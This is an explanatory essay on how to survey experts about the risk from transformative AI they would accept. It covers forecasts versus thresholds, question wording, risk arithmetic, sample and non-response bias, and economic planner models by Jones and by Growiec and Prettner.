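# Asking experts what risk from transformative AI they would accept, and how the wording of the question changes their answers

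## What the question asks, and the concepts it uses

An acceptable-risk question asks how dangerous a project may be before the respondent would stop it. For a project to build very powerful artificial intelligence (AI), one wording is "What is the lowest chance of success at which you would let this project proceed?" Someone who answers 99% would allow the project at a 99% chance of success and block it at 98%.

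Researchers have far more often asked experts how likely they think an AI catastrophe is than how much risk they would accept. Both questions produce percentages, often about the same events, so readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

### Forecasts and thresholds

A *forecast* is a person's estimate of how likely an outcome is. An *acceptable-risk threshold* is the highest probability of a stated bad outcome at which that person would still let a project proceed. Two people with the same forecast can disagree about whether a project should proceed because their thresholds differ. For example, if both forecast a 25% chance that a project will end in catastrophe, one might accept only 1%. She would oppose the project unless safety work or new evidence lowered her forecast to 1%. The other might accept 30% and go ahead, because he expects enormous benefits or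 thinks the world is nearly as dangerous without the project.

Later events can count for or against a forecast, but they cannot show in the same way that a threshold was mistaken, because a threshold depends on how good the person thinks success would be, how bad failure would be, and what would happen otherwise.

A forecast of the risk from AI does not show how much risk the forecaster would accept. Someone who forecasts a 25% risk might tolerate only 0.1%, or as much as 40%. A February 2026 survey asked AI safety leaders for the probability that humans would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The published answers come from 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The organisers also asked when highly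 capable AI would arrive and where the field should direct its resources, but not what risk anyone would accept.

These figures have limits even as forecasts. Most people who attend such a summit have already concluded that the risks deserve attention, and the question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war. To compare a forecast with someone's threshold for a particular AI project, a researcher would need that person's forecast for the same project and the same bad outcome, assuming the project goes ahead.

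AI researchers in general give lower estimates than the safety leaders. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a paper about an audience at Harvard University, cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Willingness to proceed depends on the risk a person would accept as well as the risk they forecast, so these lower forecasts don't show that the researchers are more willing than the safety leaders. For example, a researcher who forecasts 5% and accepts 0.1% is proportionally further from consenting than a safety leader who forecasts 25% and accepts 10%.

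To find the highest risk people would accept, a question about what they want has to ask for a number. A 2025 survey by Field, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces in part, asked participants when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The options were "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and "as fast as possible". Someone who chose "eventually, but not soon" might be waiting for the risk to fall to 5% or to one in a million.

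Some writers distinguish the risk people forecast from the risk they would accept. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the informal name for a person's forecast of the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the forecasts it collects range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). It separately analyzes the highest probability of catastrophe that a benevolent social planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. The planner is theoretical, so the result shows what certain assumptions imply and cannot substitute for experts' answers.

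The line is harder to see when a study contains both forecasts and judgements about them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see one another's answers and may revise their own. A panel of 272 experts together rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Five risks stayed above 10% even assuming organisations make pragmatic efforts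 to reduce them.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that a 10% probability would be unacceptable under most frameworks for governing risk. This conclusion does not come from their survey, which did not ask the panel what probability of catastrophe it would accept. The paper describes 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks, not as an objective threshold. It cites two American sources on dam safety to support the conclusion. One is the *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) of the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many of the large dams in the western United States. Its basic guideline is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per year. The figure tightens as the possible death toll rises, to 1 in 100,000 where a failure could kill 100 people, and levels off at 1 in a million.

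The Bureau of Reclamation limits these figures to its own dams and makes no claim about what risk society should accept in exchange for benefits. It also lets a dam stay above the guideline if its engineers can make a well-founded case for doing so. Applying the figures to AI is therefore an analogy. It is reasonable for showing that 10% is far outside what some safety agencies work with, but it does not show what the 272 experts would tolerate.

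### The terms of the question

The phrase "let this project proceed" leaves most of the decision unstated. A usable question has to specify the project, what counts as a good or bad result, and what happens if the answer is no.

*Transformative AI* here means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Surveys use different definitions, and many ask about AGI. The February 2026 survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone adopts it. A respondent could consider a system AGI by this definition years before it transformed society, and might accept a different level of risk for each milestone.

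*Success* is the stated good outcome and *failure* the stated bad one, but neither word has a fixed meaning in this field. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Such a person could accept much less risk of extinction than of disempowerment, and a single threshold for "failure" would not show that difference.

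The *alternative* is what happens if the project does not proceed, which could be a delay, permanent abandonment, or a rival going ahead instead. Suppose a project carries a 3% risk of catastrophe, and the respondent believes that a rival would otherwise build the same thing at 5%. He may approve the project even if he thinks 3% is far too high in absolute terms. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many companies similarly rely on "marginal risk", the difference between a system's risk and some baseline, but they choose different baselines. Thresholds that use different baselines are not comparable, even if both are 1%.

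*Scope* is the set of AI systems, projects or developers to which a threshold applies. Accepting a 1% risk from one training run means accepting much less total risk than if the 1% applies to each run that any company ever starts.

The opening question asks for a *required chance of success*, the lowest probability of a stated good outcome at which a person would let the project proceed. It is tempting to subtract the answer from 100% and report the remainder as accepted risk. This works only if every possible outcome counts as either success or failure. Suppose the project can also fizzle, leaving the world much as it was. The three probabilities must add up to 100%:

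success + catastrophe + fizzle = 100%

A respondent who requires a 95% chance of success leaves 5% for a fizzle and a catastrophe combined. If she puts the chance of a fizzle at 4%, she accepts at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a report that she accepts 5% overstates her tolerance fivefold. Another respondent might accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and not mind a 20% chance of a fizzle. He would let the project proceed at a 75% chance of success, and subtracting that from 100% would wrongly suggest that he accepts a 25% chance of catastrophe. A survey designer can remove the third outcome by defining failure as everything other than success, but "failure" then covers both a disappointing product and the end of humanity.

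A *framing effect* is a change in answers caused by describing the same choice in different words. "A 95% chance of success" and "a 5% chance of failure" describe the same choice when no third outcome is possible, so if people respond to them differently, the wording is responsible. If a third outcome such as a fizzle is possible, the two phrases describe different gambles, and different answers may be sensible.

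### Risk per unit and overall risk

A threshold also needs a unit, which regulators in other industries routinely specify. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. For AI, the unit could be a year, a system or a training run.

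Let p be the probability of the bad outcome in one unit. One unit passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the units are independent, all n of them pass safely with probability (1 − p)^n. The overall risk P, the probability that the bad outcome happens at least once, is the remainder:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Solving for p gives the risk per unit that a given overall risk allows:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

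If ten AI systems each carry a 1% risk, the overall risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Someone who would accept only 1% across all ten must hold each system to about 0.1%. Multiplying the risk per system by the number of systems gives 10% in the first case, which is close, but this shortcut gets worse as the numbers grow. For ten systems at 20% each, it gives an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 89%.

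The same arithmetic puts the Delphi forecasts and the dam guidelines on one scale. A constant annual risk of about 2.1% gives a 10% risk over five years. The basic dam guideline of 0.01% per year comes to 0.05% over five years, so the forecast level is 200 times higher. It is about 20,000 times higher than the strictest guideline, which covers failures that could kill a thousand people or more. The comparison is loose because the Delphi study also counted a financial loss with no deaths as a catastrophe.

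*Independence* means that learning how one unit turned out would not change the probability for any other. AI systems may well violate this. Suppose ten systems all rely on one safety technique, and there is a 1% chance that the technique has a flaw that makes them all fail. Each system then has a 1% risk of failing, and the chance that at least one fails is also 1%, because they fail together or not at all. The formula, which assumes independence, would have given 9.6%. For a given risk per system, shared causes like this lower the chance that at least one system fails and raise the chance that many fail at the same time.

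The error can be large. If each of the 18 Delphi risks had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85% with independent risks and 10% with risks that always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer the high figure from their results, because they did not ask for the joint probability and they think the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

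The formula holds across years if p is the probability of catastrophe in any one year, given that none has happened before, and if p stays the same every year. But more capable systems could raise p, and a frightening near miss could lead governments to impose rules that lower it.

### Who would use the answers

A developer could use a risk threshold as a decision rule. Koessler and colleagues report that companies in other industries usually compare their risk estimate with a preset limit before a high-stakes decision. If the estimate is too high, they add safety measures and estimate again. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder to justify whatever risk a finished product turns out to have. But nobody can yet measure AI risks reliably, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that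 trigger extra precautions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, capability thresholds remain the usual tool, and they do not specify how likely or how severe a harm may be.

Regulators, whom Koessler and colleagues consider the most legitimate actors to set a limit, could also use such numbers. Researchers could use the answers to learn why experts oppose a project. One expert may oppose it because she forecasts a high risk, and another because he would accept almost none. Better evidence about safety could change the first expert's mind without changing the second's. Only a survey that asks both what risk experts forecast and what risk they would accept would distinguish the two.

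Almost no one has surveyed experts on what risk from transformative AI they would accept. In *quick polls on agi doom*, posted on an online forum, the question about acceptable risk drew at most seven responses, with a median of 1%. The other direct answers are scattered statements by individuals. Most of the evidence on how wording changes such answers therefore comes from people answering other questions, in AI forecasting surveys, psychology experiments and studies of medical decisions.

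## Choosing whom to ask

An expert who names an acceptable-risk threshold draws on beliefs about AI and on values. The beliefs are about how a system might fail, whether anyone could stop it, and what it could do for medicine or the economy if it worked. The values are about whose lives it is right to risk and for what benefit. A career in machine learning improves a researcher's beliefs, but it gives them no more authority on the values than anyone else who would die if the project went wrong.

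### What technical experts know

Even on factual questions, expertise in AI covers only part of what someone needs to know to set a threshold. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median forecast of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not AI forecasting, and say they may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's future. Someone deciding whether to let a project proceed has to judge several such factors, including whether a rival would build the same system and how governments would respond to an accident.

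Many AI researchers also know little about research on AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had graduate coursework in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience. Of these, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% knew at most the name of "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising systems more capable than people. A researcher can be an excellent judge of today's models without having weighed the arguments for or against a catastrophe.

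Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argue in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), a book about hazardous technologies such as nuclear power, that even better-informed experts would not settle how much risk is acceptable. In their view, people accept options, each with its own benefits, costs and dangers, rather than risks. A risk worth taking when the other options are poor may not be worth taking when a better one appears, so there is no fixed level of acceptable risk for scientists to discover.

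Fischhoff and colleagues examined three ways of deciding how safe is safe enough, and found value judgements in all of them. An engineer who uses professional judgement to call a design safe enough has traded lives against cost, perhaps without noticing. Anyone using a formal method such as cost-benefit analysis has to put a value on a life and decide whose benefits count. The third method, which they call bootstrapping, takes the risks that society tolerated in the past as a guide to what it should tolerate now, which assumes that the past balance was right. Choosing between these methods is also partly a political decision.

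### Compton's three in a million

The best-known risk threshold set by an expert comes from work on the first atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists designing the bomb asked whether the heat of the explosion could start a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the oceans and destroy all life on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who led part of the project. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of destroying the Earth above about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued.

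Three in a million is 0.0003%, more than 3,000 times stricter than the 1% median in the small forum poll on AI. But the evidence that Compton used this number is weak. His memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), describes the conversation with Oppenheimer and gives no probability. In that version, the bombs must never be made unless the physicists firmly conclude that the bombs cannot ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who worked on the original calculations, objected in 1976 that there had never been such a probability, because the calculations showed ignition to be impossible. A 1946 Los Alamos report compared the energy that such a reaction would release with the energy it would lose, and also gave no probability. In some later retellings, the figure became "one in three million", which is nine times stricter.

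Buck may have misunderstood, or Compton may have attached a number in 1959 to a confidence he remembered from the war. Either way, the story is poor evidence of what risk he accepted, but it does show how facts and values combine in such a decision. Compton wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run a chance of ending humanity. He could use physics to work out how large the chance was, but not to decide whether running it was worse than Nazi rule. A handful of scientists made that judgment in secret on behalf of everyone alive.

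### The case for asking experts anyway

Whatever their moral authority, experts influence whether projects proceed. AI researchers can refuse to work on a system, resign over it or advise a government to stop it, so a survey should ask what level of risk would lead them to do so. They are also more likely than most people to understand what they are accepting. A respondent who doesn't know how a training run could end in catastrophe, or what a successful one could achieve, may base their answer on films.

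Experts' answers can also inform people who don't share their values. Suppose the researchers closest to a technology would require a 99.9% chance of success, and its developer claims only 95%. A member of the public learns something from that gap even if she would set a different requirement.

The main objection to asking AI researchers is that many of them have a personal stake in the answer. Their salaries, shares and reputations may depend on AI development going ahead, while most of the people at risk would get none of these benefits. This is a good reason to report the researchers' thresholds as the view of one interested group, but a weaker reason not to collect them, since researchers apply their thresholds anyway and without a survey nobody else knows what they are.

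### What experts think about setting thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the first expert survey devoted to thresholds for advanced AI, published as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Of those invited, 268 belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the other 111 were AI researchers outside that network. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements covered several kinds of threshold, including limits on a model's abilities and on the computing power used to train it. The researchers did not ask anyone to name an acceptable level of risk. Every question was optional, and between 114 and 131 people rated each statement about who should set thresholds,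 how to justify them and how many there should be.

| Statement, shortened | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder panels should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Base risk thresholds on surveys of the risk that diverse experts consider acceptable | 0.63 |
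| Base them on risk thresholds in other industries | 0.61 |
| Base them on cost-benefit analyses | 0.59 |
| Base them on the risks people accept in everyday activities | −0.02 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Different harms should have different risk thresholds | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |

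On average, respondents wanted thresholds to be set by panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected, rather than by companies or governments alone. They gave academic and research institutions the highest score (1.43) and the public the lowest (0.66) when asked whose input should count. Some warned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute meaningfully. But the respondents were experts themselves, and about a quarter of those who stated their sector worked in academia.

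One of the statements describes a survey that asks experts what risk they would accept. It scored 0.63, between neutral and mild agreement, and cost-benefit analysis and thresholds from other industries scored almost the same. These three approaches roughly match the three methods that Fischhoff and colleagues examined more than forty years earlier, and the respondents were no closer to choosing between them. They supported using thresholds from other industries, but also leaned towards agreeing (0.82) that those thresholds might not apply to AI. Schuett and colleagues found no consensus on how to justify a threshold.

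Respondents strongly supported having a level above which risk is unacceptable, but they wanted separate levels for harms such as deaths and economic damage. The score of −0.67 for a single risk threshold reflects their opposition to using only one level for all harms. A survey that asks for one number covering every kind of catastrophe would go against this preference.

Asked whether thresholds should be numerical, 32.2% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any of the 98 statements. Some may doubt that the risk can be measured. Respondents agreed (1.23) that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Respondents were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether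 this unreliability rules out a strict rule such as "if a system exceeds the threshold, the company may not release it". Someone with these doubts could still say what risk they would accept if they knew the true probability, so the neutral answers don't show that experts would refuse to give a number.

Schuett and colleagues warn that their survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because they never asked whether thresholds are appropriate or for which problems. Some participants questioned whether thresholds suit advanced AI at all. The problem is worse when a question asks directly for a number, because it assumes that some chance of success would be high enough. A respondent who thinks nobody has the right to take the risk must either reject the question or give a number that doesn't reflect their view.

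### How the choice of group could change the result

Experts in different jobs disagree sharply about AI risk, so a sample's average can depend heavily on who is in it. Field asked respondents to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The overall average was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement, partly because safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample. With the same group averages, a sample split evenly between academics and safety researchers would have averaged 2.42, on the side of disagreement.

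The groups also differed on when humanity should build AGI. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while answers from industry varied more. This suggests that the groups would also give different thresholds, though it does not show how different. There were only about ten safety researchers, and most came from the same Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

A survey designer can give respondents information but cannot give them the same values, so it matters which of the two such gaps come from. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for only about 5% of the variation. Worry about AI could also have led people to read about its dangers.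 Field tested the effect of information more directly by randomly giving respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None changed opinions much, so a few pages of background in a survey about thresholds would probably not bring the groups together either.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, came closer to asking about acceptable risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% of the AAAI survey's respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. The survey did not define "acceptable", so people with very different thresholds could all choose the first option.

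The group that AAAI asked may explain part of the 77%. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and only 19% worked for companies. Several leading companies have AGI as an explicit goal, so their staff might have answered differently. 76% of respondents also thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and some of them may have ranked its pursuit second because they considered it futile rather than dangerous. The number of people behind the 77% is also uncertain, because respondents chose which themes to answer. AAAI (2025) reports that 31% of them answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and cautions that this group was self-selected. If the same share answered the question on AGI, the 77% would represent about 113 people.

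Schuett and colleagues found some differences by employer too. Private-sector participants were roughly neutral (−0.08) on tying limits on a model's capabilities to a level of unacceptable risk, while the others leaned in favour (0.70). With 98 statements to compare, a few such gaps would appear by chance. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, had earlier surveyed experts about safety practices at companies building AGI. Staff of those companies agreed with the proposed practices more, on average, than academics and civil society did, and the groups did not differ significantly on any single practice. People who work for AI companies therefore do not reliably give less cautious survey answers, but neither survey covered what risk they would accept.

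The widest differences may be between researchers and the public. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. Most of this gap seems to come from different expectations about the benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on harms, and both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime highest.

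A threshold depends on how much good people expect from success, so researchers who expect large benefits could accept more risk than the public even if both groups valued human life identically. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, though the British researchers did not differ substantially from the rest. Still, it is a reason to ask both groups the same threshold question and how much good they expect from success. If they still disagreed after allowing for those expectations, the remaining gap would be a better sign of different values.

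### Who declines to answer

Inviting a balanced group does not guarantee balanced answers, because the people who decline might have answered differently from those who take part. The most detailed argument about this non-response problem concerns the 2023 forecasting survey by the research group AI Impacts, described by Grace and colleagues. The survey contacted about 20,000 researchers and received answers from 2,778.

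Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports objections from researchers invited to take the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't reply because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers and people keen to make their views known. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part but later regretted it, because the questions asked about human extinction without specifying how it would happen.

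AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that non-response is unlikely to have changed the main results much. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients could not have known that the survey would mention extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as the whole sample. This is good evidence that the 5% figure was not the result of AI safety enthusiasts responding in large numbers.

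It is weaker evidence about people like Dietterich. AI Impacts estimates that around 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any. Even if all of them would have forecast a 0% risk, the median among everyone who opened the survey would fall only to the current 41st percentile. But most non-respondents never looked at the questions, and their reasons are largely unknown. When AI Impacts invited people who declined its 2024 survey to explain why, only 12 did. Two mentioned fears about the effects of this kind of research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. AI Impacts admits that some non-response bias probably remains. Its figures for people who had thought little about the subject also don't test Mitchell's suspicion about seniority.

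Response rates help little in judging any of this, partly because surveys count responses differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for their own survey, counting everyone who started it. AI Impacts puts the same survey at 4%, which is close to the share of invited researchers whose answers entered the analysis. Schuett and colleagues achieved 43.8%, but from a short list in which most people already belonged to a network that advises on AI policy, so their sample may be less representative than one from a broader list with a lower response rate.

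Non-response could bias a survey of thresholds more than a survey of forecasts, because the people most offended by the question may also accept the least risk. Suppose that among 100 experts, 30 would accept no risk of catastrophe, 30 would accept 0.1% and 40 would accept 1%. The median is 0.1%. If the 30 who would accept no risk decline to answer because they consider the question illegitimate, the median of the remaining 70 is 1%, which overstates the typical expert's tolerance tenfold. A vague invitation reduces the problem but cannot remove it, since people can still leave once they read the question.

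Researchers can measure part of this effect. AI Impacts pays its respondents about $50 and suggests offering some of them much more to see whether the answers change. A survey of thresholds would have to offer the higher payment to a random part of its invitation list. If the additional people who responded had lower thresholds, the ordinary sample would probably overstate the risk that researchers accept.

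## Calculating the threshold that stated values imply

A researcher can estimate what risk an expert would accept, without asking directly, from the values the expert places on success, failure and not proceeding. A common assumption is that people should compare risky options by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under this assumption, the three values determine the lowest chance of success at which proceeding makes sense.

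### The formula

Let Vs be the value of success, Vf the value of failure and V0 the value of not proceeding. If every outcome counts as success or failure, and s is the chance of success, then the expected value of proceeding is

s × Vs + (1 − s) × Vf

Proceeding is at least as good as the alternative when this sum is at least V0. Solving for s gives the required chance of success, s*:

s* = (V0 − Vf) / (Vs − Vf)

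The formula applies when success is better than the alternative and the alternative is better than failure. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the three values matter, so we can set failure at 0 and the alternative at 1. The required chance of success is then 1/Vs, where Vs is the value of success. This chance is 80% if success is worth 1.25 and 10% if success is worth 10. In the second case, the person should accept a risk of failure of up to 90%.

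Some people think failure could be worse than extinction, for example because an AI might keep humans alive in misery. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the alternative 1 and success 10. Someone who values failure at −10 should require a 55% chance of success, while someone who equates failure with extinction should require only 10%.

In these examples, the alternative has a fixed value of 1, as it might if humanity gave up the technology for good. Now suppose that the alternative is a delay. Safety research during the delay raises the chance of success to 99%, but success is worth 2% less because it comes later. With failure at 0, the value of the alternative is

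V0 = 0.99 × 0.98 × Vs = 0.9702 × Vs

Dividing by Vs gives a required chance of about 97%. Vs cancels out, so the answer is the same whether success is worth 1.25 or 10,000. The accepted risk of about 3% is roughly the 1% risk that remains after the delay plus the 2% lost to the delay.

The same person can therefore consistently give both 10% and 97% as the lowest chance of success she would accept. If she values success at 10, the delay at 9.7 and permanent abandonment at 1, she would take up to a 90% risk of failure to avoid losing the technology forever, but only up to a 3% risk to avoid waiting for it. If a survey doesn't say which alternative it means, she could give either answer.

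### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have used the same comparison to ask how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones imagines a planner who adds up everyone's well-being over time and counts death as zero.

In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed risk of killing everyone. To compare the two, he values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. A 1% risk of losing that year is then an expected loss of 6% of annual consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the model's planner uses the AI. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, and the planner never starts. Jones says he made up both risk levels to illustrate the trade-off.

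As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to consumption. At a 1% annual risk, the planner stops using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The planner then uses the AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the overall risk of extinction reaches 33%. When γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a certain ceiling. The planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and an overall risk of 4%.

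Jones's second model is closer to a survey question about one project, because a planner decides whether to switch the AI on and all the extinction risk comes at that moment. If extinction is given a value of zero, the highest tolerable risk is 1 − V0/Vs, where V0/Vs is the required chance of success. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner also discounts future well-being by 1% a year, after allowing for births.

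For example, with γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, a person's well-being in a given year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Today's well-being is therefore 6, and infinite consumption could raise it only to 7. Total well-being over the future is 325 units without AI and 342 units with 10% growth. The planner therefore requires a 325/342, or about 95%, chance of success and tolerates a 4.9% risk of extinction. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, success would be worth only 350 units and the tolerable risk would be 7.1%.

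The planner tolerates much more risk if AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy to 200 years. At 10% growth, success is then worth 458 units, and the planner accepts a 29% risk. Longer life has this effect because each extra year adds at least 6 to total well-being, whereas extra consumption can only raise a year's well-being from 6 towards 7.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
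|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The percentages are the highest one-time extinction risks the planner would tolerate. If γ is 1 or lower, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values above 1.

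Jones counts future generations, which such calculations are often criticized for neglecting, but he discounts their well-being. He therefore repeats the calculation for infinite consumption with a much lower discount rate. If AI does not lengthen lives, the tolerable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears, because an ever larger future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk instead rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

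The 91% figure depends heavily on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays constant. A lower death rate then makes the population grow faster forever, and with little discounting this growth dominates the total. Jones checks the result with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and live for a fixed time. In that example, doubling their lifespan justifies at most a 50% risk. So concern for future generations does not always make the planner more cautious, but the highest figures depend on AI producing a larger population as well as longer lives.

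Another objection is that the planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this view could lead to lower limits. His planner must also either use the AI or never use it, with no option to wait until safety research has reduced the risk. The tolerable risks in the table are therefore a poor guide to what the planner would accept if a delay were possible.

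### Growiec and Prettner's stricter planner

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner study a similar planner and find a much lower threshold. They assume that AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. Growth then rises from 1.75% to 30% a year if the AI's goals match human flourishing, and everyone dies at once if they do not. With a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 1.5, the planner tolerates an extinction risk of at most 0.28%.

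The acceptable risk depends even more on curvature here than in Jones's model. With the other assumptions unchanged, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty when curvature is 0.7, a risk of up to 45% when it is 1, and up to about one in 87,000 when it is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates from individual behaviour are in that range.

At a curvature of 2, Growiec and Prettner's planner tolerates thousands of times less risk than Jones's. Most of the gap comes from how each model values being alive today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, at which well-being is zero. Their published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, people that far above subsistence already have 99.5% of the highest possible well-being, so even a perfect outcome can add very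 little. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. Choosing the minimum so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and changing nothing else, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

This makes 0.28% a poor benchmark for judging experts' answers, because such a precise figure depends on a choice about the scale of well-being that few respondents would recognise as their own. But it does not show that 16% is the right answer, since people may be willing to pay much more to prevent extinction than their everyday choices about money and danger suggest.

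Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would still build it as long as humanity had at least 196 more years. If the risk of extinction instead grew continuously with consumption, the planner would never build it. For someone with such views, a threshold would have to specify when the catastrophe happens as well as how likely it is.

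The planner tolerates a high risk at a curvature of 1 but is not indifferent to danger. In another of their results, that planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Like the person who answers both 10% and 97%, the planner would gamble if the only alternative were never building AI, but would also give up a great deal to make the gamble safer.

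One objection to Growiec and Prettner's main calculation is that it leaves out longer lives, which made the largest difference to Jones's cautious planners. They agree that including such benefits would favour building AI, but reply that AI could also increase other dangers, for example by helping someone design a pathogen, and that misaligned AI threatens humanity far more than the natural risks AI might remove. This is a good answer to the hope that AI would protect humanity from asteroids or pandemics, but it is less convincing about ageing, which kills most individuals without threatening the species.

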